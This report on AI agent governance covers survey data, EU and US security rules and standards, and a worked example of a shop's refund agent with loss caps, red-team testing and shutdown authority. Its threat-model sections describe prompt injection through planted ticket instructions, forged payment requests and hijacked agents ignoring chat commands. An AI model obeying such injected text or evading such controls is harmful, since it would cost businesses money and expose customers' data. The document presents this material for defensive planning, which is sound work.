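Companies are involving security teams more in AI governance. In a 2024 Adobe-sponsored ISACA survey of more than 1,800 people, only 35% of cybersecurity professionals or teams had helped develop AI policy, and 45% had no part in developing, onboarding or implementing AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Nearly half of companies exclude cyber teams*, 2024). A year later, 47% had helped develop AI governance, and involvement in implementing AI had risen from 29% to 40% (ISACA, 2025).

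### Does involving security reduce incidents?

None of these surveys shows that involving security teams reduces AI incidents. They don't even show a correlation, because none compares the number of incidents at companies that involve security teams with the number at companies that don't.

The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to linking governance with results. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early adoption of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing policies. But these figures measure how much companies use AI, not how safely they use it. The policies may not have caused the adoption either, since large, wealthy companies may have more policies and more agents.

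IAPP found that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where privacy led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led, compared with 52% overall. It concludes that privacy and ethics teams are probably better leaders. However, respondents reported their confidence, not whether they actually complied, and organisations where ethics and compliance led were larger, with 43,460 employees on average against 24,565 for the whole sample. Only 24 organisations gave security primary responsibility for AI governance, too few to show much about how well it does the job.

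IBM's breach study, which covers real incidents, found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, a standard security measure. The strength of this evidence for access controls depends on how many organisations without such a breach also lacked them. If that share were also 92%, the finding would provide no evidence that the controls helped. If it were 60%, the odds of a breach would be nearly eight times as high without the controls as with them.

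Even a direct comparison could mislead, because a company that involves its security team will probably detect more incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old runs, and a company that didn't review them would have had nothing to report. A better study would introduce security reviews in some business units before others, then have the same outside testers attack the agents in both groups. Without such a study, the best evidence for involving security is indirect. Tests show that restricting an agent's permissions can prevent many attacks, and security teams are often the ones who can impose and update those restrictions.

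## How is security built into AI governance in practice?

A company that gives its security team a role in AI governance still has to decide which questions must go to the team and what happens when the team objects. Laws settle little of this. Most binding rules require "appropriate" or "adequate" security and leave companies to work out what that means for an AI agent. Nearly all the documents that deal directly with prompt injection are voluntary.

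### What the law requires

For most business assistants in the EU, the main security duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and to test those measures regularly. This includes protecting customer records from prompt injection. A company that connected an assistant to customer records and ignored published attacks on similar products would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate. After a leak, the organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

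The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system does. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists several attacks specific to AI, including corrupted training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed, but a regulator would probably count it because an injected instruction is an outsider's attempt to alter what the system does.

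Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It is currently due to apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the act itself lists as high risk, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes these later deadlines to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026.

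One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a "harmonised" standard, which the EU publishes for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A company preparing for Article 15 therefore lacks the detailed standard that should explain how to comply with it.

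Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk". It has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage, adds that the required evaluations include documented adversarial testing.

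Companies that build on these models benefit from Article 55 but can't rely on it to protect their own products. Even a model that is perfectly protected against theft might sometimes obey instructions in a stranger's email.

### Voluntary standards and official advice

The most directly relevant standard is EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI first published it in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which built on a UK government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, including threat assessment, the supply chain, testing and monitoring. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat security testing. ETSI lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one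 under the AI Act, so developers who follow it aren't presumed to comply with the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, manage suppliers and keep improving the system. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The certificate is evidence of a working process, but it doesn't show that any particular agent can withstand an attack.

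In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It treats security and resilience as one of several qualities of trustworthy AI. Its 2024 companion profile for generative AI mentions prompt injection, which the framework doesn't. Version 1.0 of the framework was still current in April 2026, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unofficial guide.

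NIST is also writing a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In the draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) cover three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and add what AI changes. They tell security staff to protect AI systems from "adversarial inputs", which include injections. Other concerns are out of scope. The older framework covers matters such as bias and fairness, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

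This profile remains a preliminary draft. Comments closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft during the year, but its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must use instead of "artificial intelligence" under a September 2026 executive order.

The companion control overlays, which will adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, are further behind. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The overlays for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents are only planned. NIST has made more progress on terminology. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and their mitigations, with comments open until December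 18.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit companies that deploy them. The document defines an incident as an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions, which excludes anything a hijacked agent does at an attacker's direction. Practices such as securing the monitors and verifying containment before a restart would be just as useful in those cases.

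In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published guidance that explicitly covers prompt injection and gives the most direct advice on governance. It says organisations should write down who owns an agent's risk and who is legally accountable, then expand the agent's access and autonomy in phases. The people who design or operate the system should decide when the agent needs human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. The agencies also recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies already ignore this advice by using agents that read customer accounts, which contain sensitive data.

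| Document | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 | Names prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Yes | In force | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for providers of the most capable models | In force | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Published | Yes, the indirect kind |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Published | No |
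| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Version 1.0 published | Only in the generative AI profile |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No | Preliminary draft | Refers to "adversarial inputs" |
| NIST control overlays | No | Concept paper and one outline | No overlay for agents yet |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | No | Published | Yes |

A voluntary document can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. But none of these documents settles whether a particular company should let a particular agent spend money. Participants at NIST's January workshop on the Cyber AI Profile raised governance challenges and suggested adding use cases (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). The rest of this section works through one such case.

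### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop in the EU wants an AI agent to handle customer support. The agent would read customers' tickets, look up their accounts, issue refunds and reply. The shop receives 2,000 tickets a day, including 400 refund requests. The figures and job titles in this example are invented, but a real company could replace them with its own.

The table shows who takes part in each decision. The head of support owns the agent because support benefits from it, and an engineering manager runs it.

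| Decision | Who proposes | Who must agree | Who accepts the residual risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Product manager | Head of support | Nobody yet | Purpose, owners, model, tools and data |
| Risk tier | Product manager | Security and legal | Nobody yet | What the agent can read, spend and undo |
| Threat model | Engineering manager | Security and finance | Head of support or finance director, depending on the possible loss | What a hijacked agent could do, and the worst daily loss |
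| Supplier review | Purchasing | Security and legal | Head of support | Contract terms, test results for the exact model, notice of changes |
| Red-team gate | Engineering manager | Security | Whoever accepted the threat model | Results of planted attacks and forged tool calls |
| Limited release | Head of support | Security and finance | The same person | Error rates, refused actions and a timed shutdown drill |
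| Change review | Whoever wants the change | Security, if it affects the model, tools, data, permissions or limits | The same person, or someone more senior if the possible loss grows | Repeated tests and a new loss estimate |
| Restart after an incident | Engineering manager | Security, and legal if data leaked | The same person, who has to accept the risk again | Cause, damage and tests of the repair |
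| Retirement | Head of support | Engineering, security and legal | Head of support, for any records kept | Closed accounts, revoked keys and a list of remaining data |

### Registration and risk tier

Before registering the agent, the shop should ask whether it needs one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise considering simpler alternatives, including dropping the task. If most refunds follow a returned parcel, ordinary software could pay them as soon as the warehouse scans the parcel, and nothing written in a ticket could increase the payment. This example assumes that the shop has already automated those refunds and that the 400 requests are the ones that need some judgement, such as complaints about damaged goods.

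A registry is useful only if it matches the agents actually running. The agencies recommend checking this regularly and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. This makes registration hard to skip, since an unregistered agent can't reach the payment system.

The shop sorts its agents into three tiers. The lowest tier covers tools that only show text to an employee, which staff can start using under standing rules. The middle tier covers agents that can make changes the company can easily undo. The top tier covers agents that spend money, read customers' data or write to outsiders, and these go through every step in the table. The refund agent is in the top tier because it does all three.

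This internal tier is separate from the legal one. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring, but not ordinary shop refunds, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to this agent. The shop still has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The postponement didn't extend to this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

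### What a hijacked agent could cost

The engineering manager and the security team use the threat model to list who can write text that the agent reads and what the agent could do if someone took control of it through that text. Customers are potential attackers here, because they can plant instructions in a ticket or an attachment, or lie about a broken vase.

The agent's access to accounts may be a bigger danger than its access to money. If a hijacked agent could look up any account, at a rate of one every six seconds, it could read 14,400 accounts in a day. The shop therefore has customers log in before they open a ticket. Ordinary software limits each session to that customer's account, and the agent can reply only to that customer. An attacker who steals a customer's password can then reach only that customer's data.

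For refunds, the payment software pays only to the card used for the order and never more than the customer paid. This makes theft less attractive, because the attacker has to buy something first. The payment software also allows at most one refund a minute, or 1,440 in 24 hours. If c is the largest refund the agent can issue without a person, and B is the most it can pay out in any 24 hours, the worst loss in that time is

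min(1,440 × c, B).

This is an upper bound, not a forecast. It assumes the attacker controls the agent all day and has bypassed every check except the limits themselves.

On a normal day, 300 of the 400 requests are for €50 or less and average €25. Another 80 are for between €50 and €200 and average €100, and the other 20 are larger. A member of staff takes three minutes to check a request. The shop lets its head of support accept a worst daily loss of up to €10,000 and its finance director up to €50,000. Anything larger goes to the board.

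| Largest automatic refund | Limit per 24 hours | Requests staff check | Staff time a day | Worst loss in 24 hours | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | None | 20 | 1 hour | €288,000 | Board |
| €50 | None | 100 | 5 hours | €72,000 | Board |
| €200 | €20,000 | 20 | 1 hour | €20,000 | Finance director |
| €50 | €10,000 | 100 | 5 hours | €10,000 | Head of support |
| None | Not needed | 400 | 20 hours | Depends on what staff approve | Head of support |

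The product manager first proposed a €200 cap with no daily limit, which the board would have had to approve and had little reason to. Cutting the cap to €50 reduces the worst loss by three-quarters, but that is still too large for the finance director to accept. A daily limit reduces the worst loss more and takes no staff time, because ordinary refunds of up to €200 total only about €15,500 a day.

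The human check on refunds over €50 is harder to justify by money alone. With the daily limits in place, the check takes four extra hours a day, which costs about €44,000 a year at €30 an hour. It lowers the worst daily loss by €10,000, so it would pay for itself only if the shop expected more than four worst-case days a year. But it is also useful at launch, because nobody yet knows how often the agent will misjudge honest requests. The head of support therefore starts with the €50 cap and the €10,000 limit, and plans to propose higher ones later.

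Small details can undermine these limits. If the cap applies to each payment, a hijacked agent could refund a €200 order in four parts, so the cap should apply to each order. If the daily limit resets at midnight, an attack that starts at 9 p.m. could use up most of two days' limits by 3 a.m. A rolling 24-hour limit avoids this. An attacker could also use up the limit just to cause trouble, leaving honest customers to wait for staff to process their refunds.

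### The supplier and the red-team gate

The shop rents its model, so purchasing asks the supplier how long it keeps customers' data, how much notice it gives before changing the model, and whom it would call after an incident. Security asks for test results on the exact model the shop will use. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, so security should ask which of the two a supplier's robustness score measures.

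The supplier's compliance with Article 55 is worth checking but helps with few of these questions. Suppliers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. A supplier that follows the code has made commitments about its model but hasn't tested the shop's refund tool.

At the red-team gate, testers plant instructions in tickets and revise them after each failure to see how hard the finished agent is to hijack. Then they bypass the model and send forged requests directly to the payment and account software, as though an attacker already controlled the agent.

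Suppose the testers hijack the agent in 3 of 50 scenarios, and one of their 400 forged requests succeeds because two refunds for the same order, sent at the same instant, both go through. The double refund is the reason to delay the launch, even though the three hijacks may look worse. The threat model already allows for some successful hijacks, which the limits are meant to contain. The double refund is a fault in the limits themselves, and programmers can correct it. A fixed rule such as "one refund per order" should pass every test.

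A success rate of 3 in 50 can still affect the decision. If the testers had hijacked the agent in 40 scenarios, security might reasonably refuse to agree until the engineers improved it, because the shop would spend much of its time dealing with incidents.

*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is a useful starting point for the evidence file, although the refund agent isn't legally high risk. Its yes-or-no items include documented error rates and limits, and completed reports on how the system behaves in difficult conditions. A "yes" shows only that someone did the work, so whoever accepts the risk should also read the results.

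### Limited release and later changes

The agent starts by handling one ticket in ten. Its automatic refunds should then total about €750 a day, so the shop sets the daily limit at €1,000. Before the release, the head of support writes down what would justify expanding the release after four weeks: staff find errors in fewer than 2% of sampled refunds, someone has investigated every refused action, and the night shift has shut the agent down within five minutes in a drill. If these targets aren't met, the agent stays at this level or goes back to drafting refunds for staff to approve.

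Four weeks without an incident would cover about 5,600 tickets. That is good evidence about accidental errors but weak evidence about attacks, because there may not have been any. A good record in the limited release is therefore not a reason to remove the limits.

After three months at full volume, the head of support proposes raising the cap to €200 and the daily limit to €20,000. The possible loss is now too large for the head of support to accept, so the finance director decides. The finance director can now use the record of honest mistakes, which shows how often staff changed the agent's recommendation on refunds between €50 and €200. If they changed 1 in 200, the four hours of checking achieve little, but if they changed 1 in 10, the cap should stay where it is.

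When the supplier replaces the model, the shop reruns its tests and returns to the €1,000 limit until they pass. Staff can reword the agent's greeting without a review. But if the shop later wanted the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the product manager would have to start again from the risk tier, not just run a change review. That decision could count as credit scoring, which would put the agent in the AI Act's high-risk category and make Article 15 apply from December 2027.

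If an unused agent's payment key still works, an attacker who finds the key can issue refunds. Retirement is easy to neglect because an unused agent seems harmless. To retire an agent, engineering revokes its key and closes its accounts, legal decides which logs the shop must keep, and security checks whether any other system still relies on the agent's output. The registry entry stays, marked as retired, so that a later request in the agent's name raises an alarm.

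### Who can stop the agent

The support shift leader, the engineer on call and the security analyst on duty can each stop the refund agent without asking anyone. They disable its payment key and account access, because a hijacked agent might ignore an order typed into the chat.

The costs justify this. If an analyst needs two hours to investigate something odd, a hijacked agent could pay out €6,000 in that time, even with the €50 cap. If the analyst stops the agent and the alarm is false, staff must handle about 25 refunds themselves, which takes 75 minutes and costs roughly €38. Stopping the agent is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 160. This calculation uses the worst case, but even if a typical attack cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be only about 1 in 16.

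Restarting the agent requires more approval than stopping it, so that a manager facing a queue of angry customers can't switch it back on before anyone knows what happened. The shop also promises not to punish staff for false alarms, since analysts who fear blame will wait until they are certain.

### When security and the business disagree

Suppose the head of support wants the higher cap before Christmas and security objects. Security has to put its objection in writing, stating the attack it fears, the possible loss and the change that would satisfy it. A general objection such as "AI is risky" isn't enough. If the two can't agree within two working days, the finance director decides within three more and records the reasons. The existing limits stay in force until the dispute is settled.

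If the finance director overrules security, the director's acceptance of the risk expires after six months and someone has to renew it. Security can take the matter to the chief executive if it believes the finance director has misunderstood the risk, but it can't keep the launch on hold by repeating the same objection.

This procedure suits risks to the shop's own money. A finance director can decide to risk €20,000 of company funds, but can't waive customers' GDPR protections. If security and legal believe the agent could expose other customers' accounts, the shop should fix the fault before launch, however much money the agent would save. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would probably go further and keep an agent like this away from customer accounts altogether. The shop could move towards their position by giving the agent only the order number, items and payment status,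 since handling a complaint about a broken vase rarely requires a home address.

### What the board needs to know

A board can't review every agent, but it can set a limit on how much the company is prepared to lose and check whether the total stays within it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST published in October, describes how technology teams' risk registers can feed into a single risk profile for senior leaders. The refund agent's entry could be a few lines listing the worst daily loss, who accepted it, when that acceptance expires and the next planned improvement.

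Adding up the entries can reveal a risk that nobody has accepted. Suppose seven departments each run an agent with a worst daily loss of €10,000. Each department head had the authority to accept that much, so none of the decisions reached the finance director. But if all seven agents use the same model, one attack technique might work against all of them on the same day. The combined loss could then reach €70,000, which is more than even the finance director is authorised to accept.

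The board should see the combined worst loss for agents that share a model or supplier, the number of agents running without a registered owner, and the number of expired risk acceptances. It is also useful to know how long the latest shutdown drill took and how long each incident went undiscovered. The number of blocked attacks is less useful because it could rise if the filter improved, if attackers became more active, or if the filter started blocking legitimate customers.

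### A small firm without a committee

A shop with ten employees has no finance director or security team, but it can make the same decisions with three people. The employee who runs the website proposes the agent, and the owner accepts the risk. An outside IT contractor spends half a day trying to make the agent retrieve another customer's order or exceed its refund limit. The three fill in one page with the agent's purpose, access and limits, the most the shop could lose in a day, how to switch the agent off and the next review date. The contractor matters most, because the employee who set up the agent is unlikely to notice their own mistakes.

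If this shop receives eight refund requests a day averaging €25, a cap of €50 per refund and a daily limit of €400 would leave plenty of room for normal business. The worst daily loss would be €400, which the owner could accept immediately. The limits need to be set in the payment provider's settings or in other software outside the agent, and some products may not offer them.

In that case, the agent can draft the refunds and the owner can approve them. Eight requests a day at three minutes each take 24 minutes, while the larger shop would need 20 hours for its 400. For the small shop, automatic refunds may not save enough time to be worth the risk.
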